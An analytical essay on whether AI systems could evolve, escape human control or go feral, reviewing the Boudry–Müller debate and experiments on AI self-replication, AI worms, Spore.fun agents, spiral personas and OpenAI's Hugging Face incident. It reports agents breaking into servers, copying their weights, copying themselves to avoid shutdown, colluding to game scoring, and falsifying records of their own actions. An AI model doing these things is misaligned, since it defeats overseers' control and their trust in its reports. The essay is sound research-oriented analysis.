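The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a simpler case against fearing AI in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American. They argue that intelligence, like horns, is an adaptation that helps animals survive but does not produce a drive to dominate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but the females do not seek dominance, and the males only occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun also argue that AI never needed to evolve a survival instinct because it did not go through natural selection.

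This is a good reason not to expect ambition from intelligence alone. But the argument applies only if AI does not evolve. If wild animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, AI that went through the same process might acquire one too.

Eric Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) argues that AI developers select parts and methods, whereas natural selection acts on whole animals, since an animal either survives to reproduce or doesn't. Training keeps weight changes that reduce errors. Researchers keep architectures (basic designs for neural networks) that learn efficiently and training procedures that reliably produce useful models. None of these steps favours a system for keeping itself running.

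An animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, but training uses a half-trained model's errors to adjust its weights. There may also be no lasting individual to preserve, because a single AI service can use dozens of models for brief tasks and then drop them.

Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, but he worries that selecting AI to please people could damage human judgment and values, much as social media algorithms that maximise engagement have encouraged addiction and polarisation. He also thinks the ambition and self-preservation that language models imitate from human writing are easier to change than a drive around which a whole system was organised.

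Drexler says that people who think intelligence is inherently dangerous must show that all sufficiently capable AI would become dangerous, while he only has to show that some capable designs would remain controllable. This answers the claim that intelligence always brings a will to survive, but not Hendrycks's argument, which is about which designs would outcompete the others. A safe design offers little protection if companies abandon it for a more profitable one. And if an agent starts copying itself, along with its files, selection acts on the whole agent after all.

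### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026, Boudry condensed an essay about the evolvable AI paper into a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), titled *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller and colleagues published their reply on 2 July, and Boudry answered them on his blog in *What Does AI Want?*. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is and how well breeding protects people from it.

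Müller and colleagues repeat their warning that people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and so may miss rare disasters. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but he points out that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a dog that turns vicious once in its life hurts whoever is nearby, while a model with a rare flaw may be running in a million places at once. Unlike dog breeders, though, developers can test the same model thousands of times and go back to an earlier version if they find a problem.

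They also disagree about whether more useful AI is harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that selecting AI for cognitive capacity closes the gap in ability that lets people control domestic animals. Boudry replies that decades of work by programmers have made chess computers far better than any human player but no harder to control. In their reply, Müller and colleagues only repeat that there is a trade-off, and Boudry's later post doesn't return to the question.

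The chess example shows that a program can become more capable without wanting to escape. But skill at chess would not help a program leave its computer. AI agents need to write code, use accounts and get around obstacles to do their jobs, and an escaped agent would need the same skills to survive. More useful agents could therefore be harder to recapture, even if they were no more inclined to escape.

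The longest disagreement is about deception. In his essay, Boudry attributes deceptive output mostly to models' tendency to continue a story. A model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare undying love in a romance. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. An agent might use this leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences.

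Boudry replies that real deception has to serve an interest. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes have an interest in the deception because it helps them spread. He argues that a deployed language model has no such interest, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's claim in the earlier essay that AI companies retrain deceptive models and select against the behaviour in later releases. If they do, a model's future depends partly on whether they catch it deceiving. Deception can also cause trouble without serving the deceiver. An agent can get a password by lying, whatever its interests are, and Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

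Boudry also says that current AI systems have no goals beyond what people have programmed into them, and sit idle until someone asks them something. Readers of his post objected that agents now pursue goals for increasingly long periods. One cited the agents running on OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents like these can break into a computer while pursuing a task even if, as Boudry argues, they have no drive to survive.

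Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how near uncontrolled evolution is. They point to AI systems that have already copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. Boudry counters that people still set the goals, even for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But he thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest.

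They differ more on what they expect to happen afterwards. Boudry thinks domesticated AI would hunt down feral AI, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. He mentions a counterexample, in which our own ancestors were the intelligent newcomers and wiped out several species of large animals. He answers that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI, whereas the animals had no comparable ally.

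In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether a "Wuhan moment" for AI was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled AI's evolution from the start. Müller and colleagues say he misread the comparison. They meant that people knew how new diseases could pass from animals to humans and could have reduced the risk through stricter regulation.

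Boudry doubts that anyone had foreseen every route to a pandemic, since many epidemiologists considered influenza the most likely source of the next one. He agrees that banning markets in exotic animals would have been sensible, but says it would only have lowered the risk. AI regulation would also be worthwhile if it only lowered the risk. Boudry's more useful point is that regulators may be unable to predict which kinds of feral AI will cause trouble.

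Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further, saying that when the collapse of society is possible, people should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry argues that the principle tends to leave out the harm of doing without a technology. He says that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he takes seriously a narrower rule against catastrophic, irreversible risks.

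This dispute matters more for some policies than for others. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, and such a ban would sacrifice few benefits, because people can use AI without letting it copy itself unsupervised. Broader restrictions, such as those on publishing model weights, would sacrifice more benefits, and Boudry's objection is stronger in those cases.

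### When domesticated animals escape

Most domestic animals would do poorly in the wild. Drexler notes that dairy cattle produce far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to manage them. Some of the behaviour that developers train into AI would similarly handicap an escaped agent. An agent that asks permission before spending money would struggle to rent its own servers. But its coding skills would be as useful after it escaped as before, so developers are selecting for some traits that would hinder an escaped agent and others that would help it.

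Dogs can go feral without turning back into wolves. A reader of Boudry's essay said that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. The first feral AI agents might likewise keep much of the docility they were trained to have.

AI agents could lose their obedience to people much faster than dogs do. A trait with a 10% advantage needs 48 generations to spread from 1% of a population to half. That would take about a century in dogs, at two years per generation, but only two days in agents that copy themselves every hour. An agent might not need to wait for selection, since it could delete an instruction to obey people from its own files.

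Reproduction is also harder to control in AI systems than in animals, because AI systems are files that users can copy. Müller and colleagues, in a passage that Boudry quotes, argue that so many users copy and change open-weight models and agent templates that the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects for docility, later users may select for systems that evade filters or hold people's attention.

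Boudry replies that domestication has usually had many breeders. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops, often without meaning to. He says that having many breeders with varied preferences makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If some people breed AI for harmful purposes, the harm comes from their intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

That may be right about who deserves the blame, but an agent that criminals have bred to evade detection would keep that ability if it escaped. Variety also has a drawback, because a feral population can start from a single lineage. If each of 1,000 independent breeders had a 0.1% chance of producing an agent that could survive on its own, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%.

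A contagious cancer of dogs shows how different an escaped lineage can be from what people bred. Its cells came from a domesticated species, but nobody bred them to live on their own. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes how such cancers begin when cells evade the controls of the body they belong to, then spread from animal to animal as independent populations and evolve by natural selection.

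### Partners instead of rivals

Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, is more interested in the possibility that people and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that selection would act on them together. He had already suggested in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that this could begin with a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to their children's devices. Families would then pass on a combination of human and AI, and some combinations might do better than others.

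Rainey uses an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, to show how selection on partnerships can limit competition within them. Sixty communities started with equal numbers of each strain. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 communities whose colour was closest to yellow, which indicated an even mix, and started two new communities from each. After 35 rounds, both strains were still there. When the researchers instead picked the 30 communities at random, the green strain took over every time because it grew faster.

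An AI that copies itself quickly would be like the green strain. But the green bacteria were confined to their wells, and the researchers kept discarding communities where the strain had become too common. An AI that could spread without its human partner would face neither restriction.

Selection on human-AI pairs would also be slow, because a pair reproduces only when the human does. The same 48 generations would take 1,200 years at 25 years each. Such pairs would do little to stop a population of agents that was already spreading by itself.

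Companies might reproduce faster than families. Rainey suggests that a company could store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system. Someone could then copy the system to a new site and recruit staff there, creating a new company that resembled the original. Competition would favour the combinations of company and AI that reproduced most reliably.

AI lineages that already reproduced independently could also form partnerships with people. Rainey expects these partnerships to need ways of dealing with conflict, such as punishing cheats or choosing other partners, as partnerships between species do in nature. People could use such methods only while they could still refuse an AI's help or cut off its resources.

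Depending on each other would not make humans and AI equal. In the merger that produced complex cells, a bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position, essential but subordinate. In his example, companies that reproduce through their AI would tend to keep the employees who complied with the AI's routines, which would make people the domesticated species.

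## Can current AI systems copy themselves without help?

Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves. Whether they are right depends on how much of the work an AI has to do alone for it to count as copying itself. An agent that takes its model with it has to get into another machine, obtain the weights and run the model there. The copy then has to be able to do the same.

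By mid-2026, open-weight models had done all four steps in a row with no human help along the way, but only on networks that researchers had prepared for them. In other tests, people gave the agent access to the second machine, or a larger model on a separate server did the difficult work.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to copy itself from its tendency to try. Most experiments measure ability, because the researchers tell the agent to make a copy. The paper also cites earlier tests in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced, so an agent may not always need to be told to copy itself.

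### Tests of separate skills

Researchers began by testing individual skills. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) was an early attempt to judge agents by practical tasks they had to carry out alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later tested their own models on parts of the copying process. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the companies reported between April 2024 and February 2025 that Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini could do only a few of the key parts.

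The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then built a broader set of tests, *RepliBench*. Its 20 families of tasks cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, getting the money or computing power to run it, and keeping it running out of human control. The tasks range from sending a cryptocurrency payment to coordinating a network of machines. For safety, the agents worked in isolated environments, mostly with simulated banks and hosting companies.

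The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. These scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only one attempt out of 15 would still score about 50%. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can do a task at all, but an escaped agent might not get ten attempts. It could fill in a form again after a mistake, but it might be shut down after one mistake in evading its owners.

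The models were good at renting servers through hosting companies' websites and at handling cryptocurrency. None of them passed a test that imitated the identity checks banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that kept running and to obtain model weights with realistic protection. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability, since models sometimes noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who developed the tests, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

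AISI did not test the process from start to finish. A model that lacks one of the necessary skills probably can't replicate, but a model that has all of them may still fail to combine them. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of five steps will complete all five only about a third of the time.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested a complete copying process. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. Pan and colleagues extended the work to 32 models, giving each the same scaffold and ten trials. They told each agent to replicate itself but not how.

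Each trial required four things:

1. The agent logged in to a second machine, to which it had access.
2. It transferred its program code and the model's weights.
3. It installed any missing software and started the model.
4. It started the agent program, so that the copy could receive instructions.

A trial succeeded if both the model and the agent program were running on the second machine and responded to messages. The machines were isolated software environments on a physical server the researchers owned.

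Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The smallest of the eleven had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Larger models tended to do better, with success rates rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten trials. With seven successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

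Pan and colleagues present their findings as contradicting the reassuring results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the models they tested ranked well below o1 on public leaderboards. Easier test conditions probably explain much of the difference. Fudan's agents had open access to their own weights and to a second machine, so they did not have to earn money, pass an identity check or get past any protection. They still had to complete a long installation, sometimes of more than 30 steps, which takes some skill but is similar to work that system administrators do routinely.

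In a harder version of Pan and colleagues' test, the second machine lacked software, had a restricted network connection or had too little disk space, and some agents found ways around these problems. In another version, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being explicitly told to. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

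The experiment was not designed to produce a population. For a trial to succeed, the copy had to work as well as the original, but it did not have to copy itself. The researchers also reset the environment before each trial, so solutions from one trial could not help in the next. An agent that rewrote its startup routine for an unusual machine might have produced a copy with a heritable difference, but the copies did not compete, so the experiment could not test whether that difference helped.

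### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, made the agents get into the second machine by themselves. They gave each agent a single prompt telling it to break into a server and install a full copy of a model and its scaffold. They wrote 22 versions of the prompt, some of which presented the task as a security contest or as research. No one approved the agent's steps, and a run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

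The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models can't do this because their weights stay on company servers. In their tests, they kept running on those servers and instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model controlling the agent | Model it installed | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
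| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The highest figure, 81%, is for Claude Opus 4.6, which installed another developer's model, Qwen, on a server rather than copying itself. A skilled human intruder could have done the same. If Anthropic had cut off Claude's access, Qwen would have kept running, but there would have been no copy of Claude on the server. Air and colleagues included these tests to estimate what open-weight models might be able to do once they caught up.

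Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate does measure self-replication. Air and colleagues leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This makes sense for measuring ability, since anyone with the weights can retrain a model to refuse less often. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%.

The main obstacle came after breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but the helper agent it started went on to find the model's files in only 26%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, gained control in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy.

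The servers were easy to enter, however, because each had one simple weakness, which the researchers had planted, and no further defences. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and says that the outcome might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. The copying itself might also attract attention. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption, puts the model's weights at about 119 gigabytes, which would take 26 hours to send at 10 megabits per second.

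### A chain across four countries

A worm must keep spreading after the first copy. Air and colleagues tested this by having a copy of Qwen3.5-122B attack another server, and the resulting copy attack a third. The success rate was 9% for the second step and 6% for the third. In most of these runs, the researchers saved each successful copy and restarted it for the next step. When the agents had to launch the next attack themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in two of 32 runs.

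The researchers also set up four rented machines, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, copied its own weights, scaffold and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to the one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

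This chain included all four parts of self-replication and ran on real machines in different countries. But the researchers had given every machine an expensive chip that could run the model, and had set each one up so that its agent could find the next target without searching the internet for a suitable machine.

A chain can also continue with one copy per agent, while a population grows only if agents make more than one copy each on average. An agent that succeeds a third of the time and gets one attempt makes a third of a copy on average, so its line will soon die out. It would need more than three attempts before somebody removed it to have a reproduction number above one.

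Each copy in the chain had the same weights, scaffold and prompt as its parent, and there was only one line of descent, so no variant could outcompete another. The 22 versions of the prompt did differ, but the researchers wrote them and started the runs, and no version became more common by producing more copies.

In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website without being told to, instead of copying them from its own machine. This is a sensible shortcut when the model is public, but the copy would not inherit any changes the agent had made to its own weights.

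### A worm that runs its model on captured machines

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a Toronto-led team (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) went further and let an AI worm spread across a whole network. They built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and planted the kinds of weaknesses that are common in real companies. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on one machine and left it alone for seven days.

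The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Whenever it captured a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there. Many copies were on weaker devices, so they consisted only of the agent program and sent their prompts to a captured machine that ran the model. The worm therefore didn't need a company's model or an account that the company could close.

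In an average run, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent was 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training ended, by reading published descriptions of them. A programmer would have had to add those exploits to an ordinary worm.

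Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the success rates as about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying the worm afterwards. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for a full attack. He notes that the copying step relied on helper tools the researchers had prepared. This probably explains why the worm usually succeeded at copying itself, while Air and colleagues' agents, which had to choose their own method, often failed.

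Guan and colleagues think small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked technical information, so their scaffold also supplied it when needed. It split the work into stages and kept a record of what the worm had discovered. The result is good evidence of what a small model can do with expert preparation, but weaker evidence that an agent could build such a system itself. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no tools for hiding, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

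Several generations of copies aren't by themselves evidence of evolution. The worm generated a new attack plan for each machine, but a plan is heritable only if the next copy starts with it. Otherwise it is like a polymorphic virus's disguise, which its offspring don't inherit. The experiment also tested how one design spread without competition from rival designs.

Seven days would have been too short for much selection anyway. A rare variant with a 10% advantage needs 48 generations to become common. At 5.1 generations a week, that would take more than two months, and a network of 33 machines would be full long before then.

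### Small models on cheap devices

In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether an AI could spread without powerful computers. Its researchers studied parts of the process in separate experiments, and the results are easy to misread when combined.

In one experiment, researchers tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types, from a hobbyist's circuit board to data-centre chips. In another, the researchers connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and used them to run the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. It produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

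Setting up a model on such hardware would be slow too. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives setup times of 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. Even if every other step took no time, 48 generations at 28 hours each would take eight weeks.

Another experiment covered the whole sequence, from reaching a device to spreading from it to others. The researchers left eight simulated Android devices open to anyone on the network, so the agent didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

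GLM-5.2 did not copy itself onto the simulated devices, which couldn't run it because its weights take up more than a terabyte. It stayed on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on the devices. For comparison, the TV boxes had between one and four gigabytes of memory each, so holding GLM-5.2's weights would take at least 250 of them. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The small models couldn't make good use of a larger model's help even when they could ask for it.

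The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 "and stronger models" could complete the process in these simplified tests, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to do them all in sequence. The models that could complete the process were therefore too big for the devices, though the smaller ones might fit.

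In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), Michael Bailey objects to calling Anthropic's design self-replicating. His objection is sound for the GLM-5.2 test if the model is part of the agent. GLM-5.2 did the work but installed a different model, Llama, which could not take over from it. Turning off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread, even with Llama running on all eight devices.

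The objection is weaker if the agent is a personality self-replicator, which could reproduce without copying GLM-5.2. But Anthropic said it was concerned about AI that carries its own weights and needs no outside server. The company's tests did not produce such a system, and Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that they did not show AI spreading by itself across real household devices.

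In most of the eight-device test, selection also had no differences to act on, because GLM-5.2 installed the same small model on every device. Anthropic found a useful inherited difference in a separate test, where notes from earlier instances helped later ones set up a model. But the copies on the eight devices were not competing on the quality of their notes.

### Making copies that differ

Computers copy files almost perfectly, which is a problem for evolution. In Tierra, Ray had to introduce errors on purpose. When an agent transfers a file of weights, the copy is normally identical, so heritable differences would have to come from agents that edited their files before copying them, or from a less exact way of copying.

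*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a less exact way for a model to copy itself. Each model has a "genome", a computer program that it writes out when it receives the prompt "Let there be life!" Running the program creates and trains a new model. The training data include the program's own text, so the new model learns to write it out too. The offspring inherits the instructions for training a model but has to learn its own weights.

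The parent writes its genome one token at a time and chooses each token partly at random, so it can make mistakes. Suppose the genome tells the new model to train for 1,000 steps, and the parent writes 2,000 by mistake. The offspring trains for 2,000 steps on a text that contains the number 2,000, and will tend to write 2,000 in its own genome, which makes the mistake heritable. If a mistake prevents the program from producing a trained model, that line ends.

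These models are far simpler than the agents in the other experiments, and they do not break into anything. They also cannot produce offspring without outside software, which the researchers call "the box", to run the genome and prompt each new model to write it out. In the experiments with a single lineage, a model with a useful copying mistake would have had no rivals to displace.

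## Have AI agents already competed or evolved outside closed experiments?

The agents in those experiments copied themselves only onto machines that researchers had prepared, and they had no rivals. Other AI agents have operated on the open internet, where they interacted with speculators, pranksters, real companies and each other. Nobody has documented a population of them evolving without people, but several cases included part of the process, such as inheritance or competition.

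### Agents that issued coins to pay for offspring

Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 to try to create such a population. Phala sells computing power through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. It claims in its advertising that the agents "evolve without human intervention" and that this will foster AGI. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) gives a more sober account, based on the agents' transactions, 17,214 posts by the original agent and two interviews with the project's developers.

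Each agent started by issuing a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on publicity. It promoted the coin on X and used the proceeds to rent the computing power it ran on. An agent could have offspring if the total market value of its coins reached $500,000. If it missed that target within a set period, such as 14 days, it was supposed to shut itself down. Offspring inherited a file of settings, such as how often to post, and the design called for random changes to this file.

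The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six agents, four and one. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from two to three, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and finally zero. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

This is good evidence of copying but weak evidence of evolution. Adam and Eve had identical code, and Hu and Rong report no inherited setting that helped one line outlast another. They found that publicity could matter more than anything in an agent's design. Traders rushed to buy Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as the coins appeared, before either agent had done much to earn the attention. With only 14 agents, luck could easily outweigh small inherited differences.

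The agents also had to contend with traders and bots known as snipers, which watched for new coins and bought up the first supply. This could ruin a launch. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out the first generation, although this seems to conflict with the original agent's survival. The next agents spread their money over seven possible launches, and later ones abandoned any launch that looked suspicious. Hu and Rong compare this arms race to Tierra, but the developers wrote the new defences, just as programmers wrote most of the useful changes in malware.

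Adam and Eve came to behave differently because each stored its conversations on X in its memory. When a developer suggested letting the public add traits to their offspring, Adam posted a refusal and Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different memories and to chance in the model's output, not to intention. Their descendants could inherit the difference because a person, Tong, then turned the agents' experiences into separate rules for each line. Adam's line would have no protection against snipers, while Eve's would accept proposals from people.

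The agents also depended on speculators, who paid their bills by buying the coins. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes people voting on the traits of new agents. Although the agents ran in a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect, X could still suspend their accounts, and the developers could still switch off any agent.

*Conversable Complexity* (2026) emphasises that markets and online attention selected the Spore.fun agents, rather than a predefined test, but this is only partly true because the developers chose the $500,000 target. An agent could reach that target only by exciting speculators, so Spore.fun provides little evidence about whether agents could pay for their own copies by doing useful work.

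Claims about similar projects need the same care. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) presents its program as a step towards agents that live for themselves instead of serving people, but the developers had run it only on a test network, where the currency has no value. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with memory, internet access, a means of payment and a budget that works like a metabolism. They designed the budget to give the system the goal of staying in operation, so that goal did not have to evolve.

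### Instructions passed around on Moltbook

OpenClaw agents have personalities stored in text files, and they start each session by reading their logs from that day and the day before, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). What an agent records in one session can therefore influence the next. Starting in early 2026, these agents could also exchange text on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people can only watch.

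*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January and that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. Researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind those agents, or one for every 88. One researcher also showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Since registering an account doesn't create another agent, the 1.5 million registrations aren't evidence that the agent population grew that quickly.

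The text on Moltbook is a better candidate for evolution than the agents. Agents visited the site about every four hours, so a passage that led its readers to repost it could go through about 48 generations in eight days. If agents changed the wording and later readers reposted the new version, the changes would be heritable.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts telling other agents to do something were common. Potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that tried to enforce a norm, for example by warning against them. Such replies would select against risky text if they made other agents less likely to pass it on. However, the study analysed only posts and replies, so it can't show how many agents followed an instruction, or whether one version spread further because of its wording.

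It is also uncertain how many posts came from agents acting alone. People set up the agents and could tell them what to write. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. People also owned the site. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a March Reuters report that Meta had acquired it.

### Chatbot personas that users copied

In 2025, some ChatGPT users began to say that they had "awakened" a conscious being in the chatbot. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, and possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. The characters ChatGPT played for these users often talked about spirals, so she called them "spiral personas". She found almost none before January 2025, then a sudden increase at the start of April, mostly among people using GPT-4o.

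Users spread the personas with two kinds of text. "Seeds" were short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's conversation. "Spores" held information about a particular persona so a user could recreate it later, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked, even on the newer ChatGPT 5.

Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the underlying pattern of information is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then be friendly, or even sincerely well-meaning, while the text behind it spread in ways that harmed the user. Selection would favour text that was copied more, whatever persona it produced.

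The seeds probably came closer to natural selection than the Spore.fun agents did. They differed, users copied them, and some are likely to have spread further because of how they were written. But Lopez did not trace which seeds came from which. She also thinks the main themes arose independently in most conversations. Her evidence is that users were upset to find that other people had apparently stolen their insights. Many of the personas may be alike because they came from the same model, rather than because they inherited anything from each other.

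Seeds have also had few generations in which to evolve if each round of copying takes days or weeks, as Douglas points out. At one generation a week, there would have been about 18 between the start of April and 7 August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A seed that spread 10% better than its rivals would need more than 18 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, but one that spread twice as well would need only about seven.

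Douglas predicted that if selection was strong, separate variants should appear that suited different ways of spreading, such as public posts or long private relationships. He wrote that it would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026.

The personas depended on people and on OpenAI. Users pasted the seeds, posted the personas' manifestos and set up forums for them. Lopez noticed that the phenomenon declined in August 2025, probably because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. Users then campaigned to get the model back and succeeded within days. This fits Müller and colleagues' point that people who are fond of an AI may keep it running. However, restoring GPT-4o didn't favour one seed over another.

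One reader objected to calling the personas parasites, because users may have thought they were helping a conscious being in trouble. Lopez replied that a host's willingness doesn't make a parasite harmless. The personas' effects on users matter, but a text can spread whether people copy it out of kindness or because it manipulates them.

### What the Hugging Face agents passed on

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's real systems. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an AI-testing organisation, and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

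OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to attempt cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could get passing scores on the impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of this was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release.

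METR's main findings don't include any agent copying itself. OpenAI launched the agents in batches and provided their computing power. The agents also exploited someone else's resources by using a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. But many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and activity then fell sharply.

The agents passed on what they had learned. One of them set up the main message board, and another agent with the same task found it about ten hours later. The first agent gave its research to this successor. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the first agent was running out of computing budget and that its successor had more. The successor took a similar name and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the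 assignments on the board.

This resembles the inheritance of acquired knowledge, but the first agent had not produced its successor, since OpenAI had launched both.

Agents also spread techniques to each other. Some developed tools for falsifying the record of their own actions, improved them, and shared them on the board. METR found clear signs that agents had used these tools in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, mostly in small tests. The tools could have started an evolving population of programs, with agents as hosts, if different versions competed to be copied. METR's account describes agents deliberately improving the tools over a few days, but it doesn't measure whether some versions displaced others.

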